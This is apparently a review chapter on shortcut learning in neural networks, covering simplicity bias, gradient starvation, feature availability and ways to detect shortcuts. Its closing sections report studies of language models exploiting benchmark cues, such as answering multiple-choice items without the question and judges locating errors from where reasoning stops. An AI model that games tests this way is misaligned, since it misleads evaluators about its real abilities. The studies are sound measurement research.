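When several rules fit the training data, as they did for the stars and moons, the data alone don't determine which one a network learns. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it learns the easiest. They borrow the idea from linguistics, where the "principle of least effort" describes how speakers reduce their effort, for example by shortening "airplane" to "plane". The effort a word takes depends on its length, the anatomy of the speech organs and the speaker's previous experience. Similarly, they argue, how easy a rule is to learn depends on the network and how it is trained.

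The claim that networks learn the easier rule is useful only if researchers can tell which rule is easier before the network has learned it. If "easy" just means "what the network learned", the claim is true by definition. The 2020 paper offers no measure of ease, but it recommends finding out what makes a solution easy. Later researchers proposed several measures.

### Four sources of inductive bias

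Inductive bias is everything that makes some rules easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues divide it into the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimiser.

A convolutional architecture makes it harder for a network to use location. It also suits photographs so well that even untrained convolutional networks can help remove noise from an image or fill in missing parts. The shortcut opportunities come from the training data, and larger datasets rarely remove them.

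With cross-entropy loss, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. An example with p = 0.99 therefore has a fiftieth of the effect of one with p = 0.5. If the network already reaches p = 0.99 on a photo of a cow by using the grass, there is little error left from which it could learn the cow's outline.

The usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights in steps, each based on a small batch of examples. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that it tends to find simple functions. They add that large steps favour simple patterns shared by many examples, while small steps make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise.

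It is hard to say how much the architecture and the optimiser each contribute. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes research that found a bias towards simple functions in untrained networks with random weights and traced it to activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If this is right, some of what the 2020 paper attributes to the optimiser comes from the architecture.

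### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple predictive features and neglect complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined simplicity independently of what a network learns. They measured a feature's complexity as the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone.

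The simplest feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separates them. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes occupy five alternating stretches of the number line, so separating them takes four cuts. The researchers built each example from one simple feature and 49 of these slab features. Each of the 50 features predicted the label perfectly on its own.

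To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex slab features at once changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. The networks were able to learn the slab features, since they reached 100 per cent accuracy when the simple feature was removed.

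In a version with pictures, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other paired the digit 1 with a truck. Four standard networks, including a ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit, although GoogLeNet could classify the photographs alone with 95.4 per cent accuracy.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less reliable, so that it gave at most 95 per cent accuracy, while each of the complex ones (now with seven slabs) still gave 100. Six fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature and scored 94 to 95 per cent on new examples. This differs from the standard picture of a shortcut, because the easy rule lowered accuracy even on an i.i.d. test. The networks scored 98 to nearly 100 per cent on their training data, more than the simple feature allowed, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions,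 as in the cow-and-camel experiment by Bayat and colleagues.

The paper also proves a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and one three-slab feature. After training, the weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the slab feature by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is exactly zero for any example far enough on the correct side of the boundary.

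These datasets were purpose-built, and how extreme the bias appears may depend on how one looks for it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digits and photographs, treated the leading components of a spectral analysis as the most important features, and found networks that do use the photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier studies used partly artificial images because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". They supply a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

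### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is a mechanism that could produce simplicity bias. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a theory of training with cross-entropy.

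A calculation with two features shows the basic effect. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let every example have the features x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y. Both features predict the label perfectly, but the first is three times as large. A linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ gives the correct label the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(3w₁ + w₂)).

The push on w₁ is 3(1 − p) and the push on w₂ is 1 − p, so if both weights start at zero, w₁ stays three times as large as w₂ throughout training.

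| Probability of the correct label | Push on w₂ | w₁ | w₂ | Probability from the second feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.38 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.07 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

By the time the classifier is 99 per cent sure of every label, the gradient on the second weight has fallen to a fiftieth of its starting value. If the second feature had been the only one, w₂ would have reached 4.6 at the same level of confidence, instead of 0.46. If the first feature then indicated the opposite label in new data, the classifier would get every example wrong, even though the second feature still indicated the correct one.

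The same arithmetic may explain why a few counterexamples can help as much as they did in CoinRun. If the first feature were misleading in some training examples, p would stay low for those examples, and they would keep increasing w₂.

Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation more generally. They write zⱼ* for the network's response to feature j at the end of training and sᵢ for the strength of feature i. Feature i starves feature j if

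dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0,

that is, if making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. They prove that this happens when training couples two features of unequal strength. The proof applies to very wide networks, whose output they approximate as a linear function of the weights.

They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When a straight line could not separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly to open a narrow straight gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and standard methods against overfitting made no difference.

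To test the role of the loss, the researchers trained networks to tell low digits from high ones in Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits. Colour agreed with the label in 80 or 90 per cent of the training images, depending on the group, but in only 10 per cent of the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7 per cent accuracy on the test. The researchers then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that the loss no longer pushes it to learn. Accuracy rose to 68.4 per cent, close to the 73.0 per cent of a network trained on grey images. The changed network still learned colour, and did as badly as the ordinary one when shown colour without digits, but it also learned the digits.

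This shows that the loss affects which features a network learns, but it is weaker evidence that networks favour easy features. The researchers had made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75 per cent of them, while colour predicted about 85 per cent of the training labels. A learner with no preference for easy features would therefore also have relied on colour. The researchers also tuned all the methods on the test images, as is usual for this dataset.

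Starvation can prevent overfitting when the strongest features also hold in new data, because the network ignores the weaker ones. To illustrate when starvation is harmful, Pezeshki and colleagues describe a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can score perfectly on the book either by learning to play chess or by following the arrows. In their view, learning the arrows is fine as long as the network also learns chess.

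### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, object that "strength" in the starvation theory mixes two things: how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can use it. They call the first predictivity and the second availability. For a feature z whose sign indicates the class, predictivity is

ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)),

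the share of examples in which the feature points to the right label. Availability covers whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than its statistics alone would justify.

Their synthetic task varies the two separately. Each example starts as two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature, drawn from bell curves whose centres depend on the label. The program multiplies each number by its own random direction in 100 dimensions and adds the results to make the input. Amplification makes a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger factor α. Nesting makes a feature less available by passing it through one or more random nonlinear layers that the network has to undo.

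Some reliance on the shortcut is correct in this task, because it carries information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare the trained network with the statistically optimal classifier. They present both with a grid of 900 test points and calculate how much more closely the answers follow the shortcut than the core feature. Then

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier.

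When the core feature and the shortcut both had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, for example when its predictivity was 0.85 and its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias toward the more available feature. Networks also favoured a feature near the surface over one nested under several layers.

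Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. Linear models can also be biased, however, as the classifier in the starvation calculation was towards the larger feature. Both features in that calculation fitted every example, so the data did not determine the balance between them. In Hermann and colleagues' data the features sometimes disagree, and training can use the resulting errors to correct the balance.

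Their networks were trained with squared error, so cross-entropy cannot be the only cause of the bias. But the gradient of squared error also falls to zero once the output is right, so something like gradient starvation could still contribute.

They also derived a condition for the switch from one feature to the other. It rests on the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks learn. If aᵢ is a feature's availability and μᵢ the distance of its bell curves from zero, which grows with predictivity, a ReLU network is more sensitive to feature 1 when

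a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂.

Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to μ of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive feature should dominate once it is about 1.24 times as available. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. Hermann and colleagues call the bias inevitable in nonlinear networks, but their proof covers only two-layer networks and replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler curve. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, so the condition predicts the direction of the bias better than its size.

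In images, making a feature larger can have the same effect as amplifying it. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger, even when it was the less predictive of the two. This may help explain why backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, influence networks so much.

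Experiments on Waterbirds tested the effect of availability. With the bird's predictivity fixed at 0.99, the networks were far more sensitive to the background's predictivity than an optimal classifier would be. Enlarging the birds, cutting out parts of the background, removing its colour or adding noise to it each made the networks rely more on the bird. None of these changes altered the link between background and label, so the effect must come from availability.

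Availability depends on more than area. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in each CIFAR-10 training picture, using the same position and colour for every picture in a category. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures got 15.56 per cent of normal test pictures right, compared with 94.01 per cent after normal training. Although each change covered only one pixel, the researchers had searched for positions and colours that differed strongly and consistently from the original images. The network also reached 90 per cent training accuracy with much smaller changes to its initial weights than it needed on the normal pictures.

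### Order of learning in reading models

The language models that failed in earlier examples could often learn the intended rule from suitable data. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built pairs of SQuAD questions to investigate why models learn shortcuts instead. In one pair, the harder version asks who was rated the most powerful female musician, and the passage says that Beyoncé was named the most influential music girl. The passage also mentions another person, Lisa, so a model has to recognise the paraphrase. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about Lisa, so a model can answer by picking the only person's name.

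They first trained BERT on each kind of question separately and found the shortcut questions easier by two measures. BERT reached an F1 score of 90 per cent after 250 steps on the shortcut questions and after 350 on the harder ones. They also blocked part of BERT's last layer to see how much of it each task required. To score 91 per cent, BERT needed 96 hidden units for the shortcut questions and 384 for the harder ones.

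When Lai and colleagues mixed shortcut questions with harder ones, scores on the shortcut questions rose first. With 10 per cent shortcut questions, the gap between the two scores for BiDAF, an older reading model, peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as the model improved on the harder questions. When the share was 90 per cent, the model stayed at about 85 per cent on shortcut questions and made little further progress on the harder ones. Lai and colleagues suggest that the few remaining errors did too little to drive further learning, which is another example of the starvation mechanism.

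BiDAF's final score on the harder questions fell from 69 per cent with no shortcut questions in training to 55 per cent when shortcut questions made up 90 per cent of the training set. The training set stayed the same size, so the second model was trained on only a tenth as many hard questions, which may be a simpler explanation for some of the drop.

### Frequent words and the long tail

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, looked for the source of ease in word counts. They scored each word w for each label y by its local mutual information:

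LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y | w) / p(y)).

The logarithm measures how strongly the word indicates the label, and the first factor measures how often the two occur together. A common word with a moderate link to a label can therefore outrank a rare word with a perfect link. With three equally frequent labels, a word with p(w, y) = 0.01 that appears with the label half the time scores about 0.004, while a word with p(w, y) = 0.0001 that always appears with it scores about 0.0001.

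Sorted by this score, the words form a long-tailed distribution. The small head of high-scoring words is mostly function words, negations, numbers and punctuation, while the long tail contains most of the words that carry a sentence's content. Du and colleagues argue that models concentrate on the head and learn the tail poorly. They measured this with integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input word contributed to a prediction. In 25.3 per cent of MultiNLI training examples, the most influential word for BERT was in the top 5 per cent of the distribution. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the figure was 10.8 per cent.

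These percentages are hard to interpret on their own because words such as "the" and "not" make up a large part of ordinary text, so even a randomly chosen word would often come from the head. A second experiment is more persuasive because it changes the data. The researchers put an unusual quotation mark at the start of the hypothesis in a tenth of the entailment examples. When they added the mark to every example in a hard test set, a smaller version of BERT labelled all of them "entailment". The distinctive, perfectly predictive token had overridden the rest of the input, much like the single pixel in CIFAR-10.

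Du and colleagues also report that models learn shortcut examples first, but they partly assume this when they identify those examples. They rate an example as more of a shortcut if the model's prediction and the words it is based on are similar after the first pass through the data and at the end of training. Examples chosen this way are bound to include many that the model learned early.

### Measuring ease before training

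Hermann and Lampinen (2020) provide the measure closest to the one the 2020 claim requires. In *What shapes feature representations?*, they found that how easily a feature could be read from an untrained network helped predict whether the network would use it after training. The networks sometimes favoured an easily read feature over one that predicted the label better. The table shows which measures researchers can obtain without looking at the outcome those measures are meant to explain.

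| Work | Measure of ease | Independent of the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Number of straight pieces in the boundary | Yes, for designed features |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Strength in the untrained network | Yes, but includes predictivity |
| Hermann and Lampinen | Readability from the untrained network | Yes |
| Hermann and colleagues | Amplification, nesting, size in the picture | Yes, when the researchers set them |
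| Lai and colleagues | Steps and hidden units needed for each kind of question | Yes, from separate training |
| Du and colleagues | Local mutual information | Yes, but includes predictivity |
| Du and colleagues | Similarity of the early and final model | No |

The general definition of availability would fail this test because it refers to how much a model uses a feature. When Hermann and colleagues infer from networks' overreliance on backgrounds that backgrounds are more available, they are restating the result. They avoid this circularity when they later change the backgrounds, because they predict what each change will do.

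So the claim that networks learn the easier rule has content, but the measures of ease do not reduce to one scale. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) adopts the terms predictivity and availability and notes that availability is hard to define uniquely. It lists rival definitions of a simple feature, including low frequency, the number of parameters a model needs to learn it, and readability before training.

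Other work proposes explanations based on quantities that researchers can calculate from the data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that networks first learn the features that vary most in the raw input. In its version of Colored MNIST, colour accounts for 25.43 per cent of the variance. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks relied on a few low-frequency components (broad, gradual variations in an image), although fine detail predicted the labels better. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the same kernel approximation as Hermann and colleagues and links shortcuts to the patterns that such a network learns fastest. It shows that shortcuts can still dominate when the margin, the distance between the examples and the decision boundary, is controlled, so a preference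 for wide margins cannot be the whole explanation.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that which rule is easier to learn depends on the amount of data. They treat learning as compression, so the easier rule is the one with the smallest total length, counting both its description and the corrections needed to recover the labels. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of correction per example, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The shortcut has the shorter total below 2,250 examples, and the intended rule has the shorter total above that. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the features networks used changed with the amount of data in the order the theory predicts.

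This qualifies the 2020 paper's remark that more data rarely removes shortcuts. More data of the same kind can help if the intended rule predicts the labels better than the shortcut does. It cannot help in the stars and moons example, where both rules predict the labels perfectly and the longer rule therefore has no advantage in accuracy to offset its extra length.

Pretraining can also change which rule is easier for a network to learn. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa language models on examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. It concludes that pretraining can teach a model to favour the grammatical rule, but only with a great deal of text. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), an earlier study by Lovering and colleagues found that a feature's influence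 on a fine-tuned model could be predicted from how easily the feature could be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contained. A cue that is a shortcut for one model may therefore have little influence on another that was pretrained on more text, even if both are fine-tuned on the same examples.

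## How shortcuts are detected

A model that uses a shortcut can score as well on an i.i.d. test as one that uses the intended rule, so detecting the shortcut requires other evidence. Geirhos and colleagues begin by arguing that a dataset is useful only while it is a good proxy for the ability researchers want to measure. ImageNet's makers wanted to measure object recognition, but BagNet classified most of the images from small patches. Reproducing the labels has little value in itself, since a lookup table could do it.

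Geirhos and colleagues argue that researchers should never credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain the result. The rule guards against people's tendency to assume that when a machine succeeds at a human task, it used a human method. They adapted it from Morgan's Canon, which Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1903 to address the same problem in comparative psychology. Under Morgan's Canon, researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one can fairly explain it.

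Whether a shortcut adequately explains a model's score depends on how much of that score it accounts for. In the argument task that Niven and Kao studied, the word "not" was enough to beat chance, but it accounted for too little of BERT's score to be an adequate explanation on its own.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing how much a shortcut could explain by trying baselines that should fail because they lack something the task supposedly requires. One example is a model that answers questions about a film without access to it. They add that a baseline's good performance does not show that networks cannot acquire the ability the task was meant to test.

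### Conditions for a good o.o.d. test

Geirhos and colleagues want o.o.d. tests to become standard practice, and they set three conditions for a good one:

1. The test data differ clearly from the training data, though people need not be able to see how. In doubtful cases, researchers can train a classifier to tell the two sets apart.
2. The test has a well-defined intended solution. White noise would be a new kind of input for a network trained on photographs, but it has no right label.
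3. Most current models struggle with it.

One test that Geirhos and colleagues list, ObjectNet, consists of photographs that control for background, rotation and viewpoint. A chair on its side is still a chair, so the intended answer is clear, and researchers can check which of the three changes causes the errors. Another, ImageNet-A, contains natural photographs that several leading models of the time consistently got wrong, so it meets the third condition by construction. However, a low score does not identify a shortcut, because a photograph can be hard for many reasons.

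A test can meet the conditions even if the suspected shortcut still works on it. Data from a new source can contain the same shortcuts, as Štefánik and colleagues found with question-answering datasets.

The third condition makes every test temporary, because it depends on the models as well as the test. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In one, a model reads that Joan made sure to thank Susan for all the help she had received, and must say who received the help. The designers wanted to avoid the loopholes of open-ended conversation in the Turing test. When language models began to do suspiciously well, researchers looked more closely and found more shortcut opportunities than the designers had expected.

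A rising score can mean that models have acquired the ability being tested or that they are relying on a cue in the test. A passing score is easier to interpret when the test targets one known shortcut. For example, GPT-4 correctly answered every non-entailed word-overlap pair in HANS. The overlap rule gets all of these pairs wrong, so GPT-4 cannot have been following it.

### The methods in the language surveys

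Later surveys expanded this advice into lists of specific methods. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) lists out-of-distribution test sets, adversarial edits, shuffled word order and feature attribution. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022), which covers models that answer questions about a passage, sorts the methods into four groups: adversarial data, models given only part of the input, tests of intermediate steps and tests of component skills.

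| Method | What researchers do | Sign of a possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| O.o.d. test set | Use data on which a suspected cue misleads | The score drops sharply |
| Adversarial edit | Change an example in a way that would not mislead a person | The model gets the changed example wrong |
| Shuffled word order | Scramble the sentences | The score hardly drops |
| Feature attribution | Estimate how much each word contributed | Cue words contribute most |
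| Partial-input model | Withhold the question or the passage | The score stays high |
| Intermediate steps | Ask about each step towards the answer | The final answer is right but the steps are wrong |
| Component skills | Test negation, time or reference separately | The model does the task but lacks the skills |

Ho and colleagues use "external" for methods that ignore the steps between question and answer, such as adversarial data and partial-input models. They use "internal" for methods that examine those steps or the skills a person would need for them, so neither term refers to the inside of the network.

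### Adversarial edits and shuffled words

Some tests for shortcuts edit the input without changing the right answer. The best-known example is the distractor sentences that Jia and Liang added to SQuAD passages. Ho and colleagues also describe an automated search by Wallace and colleagues for trigger phrases that work on many passages at once. The triggers produced the same answer to 72 per cent of SQuAD's "why" questions.

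Other edits change the right answer, so a model that gives its old answer has missed the change. To build contrast sets, experts altered passages slightly so that the right answer was different, and models performed much worse on the altered passages.

Edited examples are good evidence of shortcut learning only if they are sound. Ho and colleagues cite a check that found two attack methods often changed a text's meaning or introduced grammatical errors, and a survey of 378 people in which many altered texts fell short of human standards. Both concerned text classification and entailment, and Ho and colleagues want the same checks for reading comprehension.

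Shuffling words tests whether a model needs grammar. Du and colleagues report that models pretrained on sentences with randomly shuffled words still reached high accuracy after fine-tuning. Another study found models insensitive to word order across GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. Du and colleagues conclude that the models did not use syntax and succeeded almost entirely by learning which words occur together.

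The results may reflect the benchmarks more than the models. If an example can be solved from its words in any order, a model that understands grammar will also solve it after the words are shuffled. Some questions do depend on word order. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) presents bAbI, a set of 20 artificial reading tasks, each built to test one skill. Two of its questions, "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?", contain the same words but have different answers. A model that ignores word order must give both the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong.

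### Withholding part of the input

A partial-input baseline generalises the hypothesis-only test from NLI. Researchers remove part of the input from both the training and test sets, then train and test a new model on what remains.

Task 18 of bAbI, for example, is about the sizes of objects. In one story, the football fits in the suitcase, the suitcase fits in the cupboard, and the box is smaller than the football. A model must answer whether the box will fit in the suitcase (yes) and whether the cupboard will fit in the box (no). Weston and colleagues intended models to find the answers by combining the sentences.

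In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained a memory network on this task, first with the proper stories and then with randomised ones, so that only the questions carried information. It scored 93 per cent with the proper stories and 91 per cent with the randomised ones, probably because objects keep much the same sizes from story to story, so a model can learn once that cupboards do not fit in boxes.

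In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences and fills in a missing word in the next one. When the missing word was a verb, one kind of network scored 55.7 per cent without the 20 sentences and 52.5 per cent with them. Another version of the network often did about as well with only the last of the 20 sentences as with all of them. Reading a long passage, which seems to be what makes the task difficult, therefore mattered little to these models' scores.

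Giving a model only part of the input cannot reveal a shortcut that depends on the whole input. On SQuAD, a leading model had an F1 score of 79.1 per cent with the question and passage, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. Kaushik and Lipton called the dataset unusually carefully designed. Yet Jia and Liang had shown a year earlier that SQuAD models match words between the question and the passage, a shortcut that requires both.

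Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made the same point with an artificial dataset. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that the pair of code words determined the label. For instance, A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. Each code word appeared equally often with all three labels, so neither sentence alone helped predict the label, but a model given both could score 100 per cent without understanding either.

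Feng and colleagues found a milder version in SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1 per cent. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6, so one word solved 15 per cent of the examples that had seemed to require the whole premise. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the added word was "camera", and the model correctly chose contradiction. In similar training examples, children were smiling at cameras. They call this an artefact, although a person might also guess that a child in front of a camera is smiling.

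### Testing steps and skills

A question such as "Who was born first?" requires a model to find two dates and compare them. Researchers can check for shortcuts by asking about each step separately. Ho and colleagues report that models built for multi-step questions often got the sub-questions wrong even when they answered the full question correctly. In a related test on dates, a model could subtract one number from another but not one date from another, even after fine-tuning on the reasoning questions.

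The main example for component skills is CheckList, a collection of small tests of basic language abilities. In one test, a model read that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor. When asked who was not an actor, it incorrectly answered "Mark".

Ho and colleagues consider these internal methods easier to interpret and closer to how people answer questions. But a model can fail a sub-question because its wording is unfamiliar, and finding that a model lacks a skill does not show which rule it used instead. The CheckList error suggests that the model matched the word "actor" and ignored "not", but a single error could have other explanations.

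### Which words mattered

Feature attribution scores each word by its contribution to a prediction. In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023), Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues combined it with the 2020 definition of shortcuts to search for them automatically. They used a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MultiNLI, with ANLI, a dataset designed to be hard for models, as the out-of-distribution data.

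Their program first ranks the words of an example by integrated gradients, then masks them one by one, starting with the least important, until the predicted label changes. The words still visible just before the change are the trigger. For each trigger w and label l, it calculates three quantities:

- **Generality:** the share of o.o.d. examples containing w that the model labels l.
- **I.i.d. accuracy:** how often the model is right when it gives the label l to a MultiNLI example containing w.
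- **Δ:** the model's F1 score on o.o.d. examples containing w, minus its score on all o.o.d. examples.

A trigger and a label count as a shortcut if generality is above 50 per cent, i.i.d. accuracy is above 70 per cent and Δ is sufficiently negative. For "not" in the hypothesis and the label "contradiction", the values were 55.0, 94.5 and −55.6. The model's overall F1 on ANLI was 77.8, so a Δ of −55.6 means that it scored only 22.2 on examples with this trigger. "Never" had a higher generality (80.3), but F1 fell much less (−9.0). The program also linked "soon" to the neutral label, with a Δ of −6.5, a cue that the researchers had not seen reported.

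These numbers are more informative than attribution scores alone, which cannot show whether using a word is a mistake. But they do not prove that the word caused the errors, since sentences with "not" may be harder for other reasons, and a cue may fail more often in ANLI than in ordinary text. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check the shortcuts they find against the model's actual reasoning. Their program also looks only for particular words, so it would miss shortcuts based on word overlap.

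Other methods trace a prediction to training examples instead of words. Du and colleagues report that the most influential examples for NLI models often share an artefact, such as high overlap between premise and hypothesis.

### A shortcut that exists and a shortcut that a model uses

As with hypothesis-only scores, a good score on partial input does not show that a model given the full input uses the shortcut. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in NLI, points out that the score also does not identify the cue.

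Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested a RoBERTa model trained on complete SNLI pairs. They chose test examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise to change the correct label. For example, they kept the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, but changed the premise from her walking the ox through a green field to her riding it in the Sahara.

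A model that ignored the premise would have given its old answer and been wrong. RoBERTa got about 73 per cent of the 300 edited SNLI examples right, so it clearly used the premise. But its accuracy ranged from 90 per cent, when the label changed from contradiction to entailment, to 42 per cent, when it changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger overlook the lowest figure when they describe accuracy as consistently above 70 per cent. Their title's claim that models "don't" ignore context is also too strong, since they concede that some artefacts still overrode the context.

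A larger study found that how much models use the premise depends on the dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced each premise with one from a random other example, which should make the relation between premise and hypothesis neutral. They then counted how often models changed an earlier prediction of entailment or contradiction. Models fine-tuned on MultiNLI did so in only 47 to 82 per cent of cases.

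Elazar and colleagues applied the same kind of swap to SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD with some unanswerable questions, and expected the model to give no answer. Models changed their answers in 98 to nearly 100 per cent of cases. Partial-input models did well on both datasets, but models given the full input ignored part of it only on the earlier one. Elazar and colleagues warn that a model relying on word overlap would pass their test, because randomly paired sentences share few words.

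In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied benchmarks in which a language model judge reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and has to name the step that went wrong. The makers of one benchmark had caused an error at a single step of each 30-step run. In 310 of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at exactly that step, so a judge could find the error by choosing the last step with any reasoning. This cue strongly affected some models and barely affected others.

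On the original benchmark, two small models fine-tuned on its labels scored 99.7 to 100 per cent, while GPT-4.1, which was not trained on it, scored 58.8. Xu and Gao then had DeepSeek V4 Pro write task-related reasoning for the later steps, without moving the error. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, but the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99. A word classifier that could not detect where the reasoning stopped also lost 9 points, so the added text may explain losses of about that size, but not the much larger ones.

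### Answering without the question

Partial-input results are harder to interpret with general-purpose language models, because these models can reason about the missing input. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common letter, by up to 33 percentage points. The highest score was 58.5 per cent, by Llama 2 on HellaSwag. People wrote that benchmark's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped.

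They considered three explanations:

- **Memorisation.** They gave the models the questions with blank or identical options, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could beat guessing. The models barely did so in one case and not at all in the others, which makes exact memorisation an unlikely explanation.
- **Cues in the options.** The models also judged each option separately. On two of the benchmarks, ARC and MMLU, this worked less well than having all four together, so the models were probably comparing options as well as reacting to individual ones.
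- **Inference.** The models wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, they did about as well this way as when they chose directly from the options.

Balepur and colleagues examined 50 cases from ARC, a set of school science questions, in which Llama 2 had reached the right answer by inventing a question. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42 per cent of those questions matched the original in meaning, though never word for word. The model could therefore sometimes recover the question when told to try, but this does not show that it does so unprompted. The two methods succeeded on the same items more often than expected by chance, but agreement was moderate (an average Cohen's κ of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Balepur and colleagues conclude that inference explains part of the result and that artefacts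 may explain the rest.

Newer models can do more with the answer options alone. GPT-5 scored 55.7 per cent on ARC without seeing the questions in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025). The researchers also read 180 reasoning traces from three other models. When a model tried to infer the missing question, its guess matched the original 83 per cent of the time if it chose the correct answer and 9 per cent of the time if it chose a wrong one. The traces passed several standard checks, but they are only weak evidence of how the models chose their answers.

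Some of the successes clearly came from shortcuts. One question was which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

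The traces suggest that models often used knowledge and inference that the questions were meant to test, although under Morgan's Canon every such success would be attributed to a cue like the kitchen one. But a model that works backwards from the options may still do worse when there are none. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance in use when the models reasoned only before they were given the options.

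## How surveys of fine-tuned language models adapted the account

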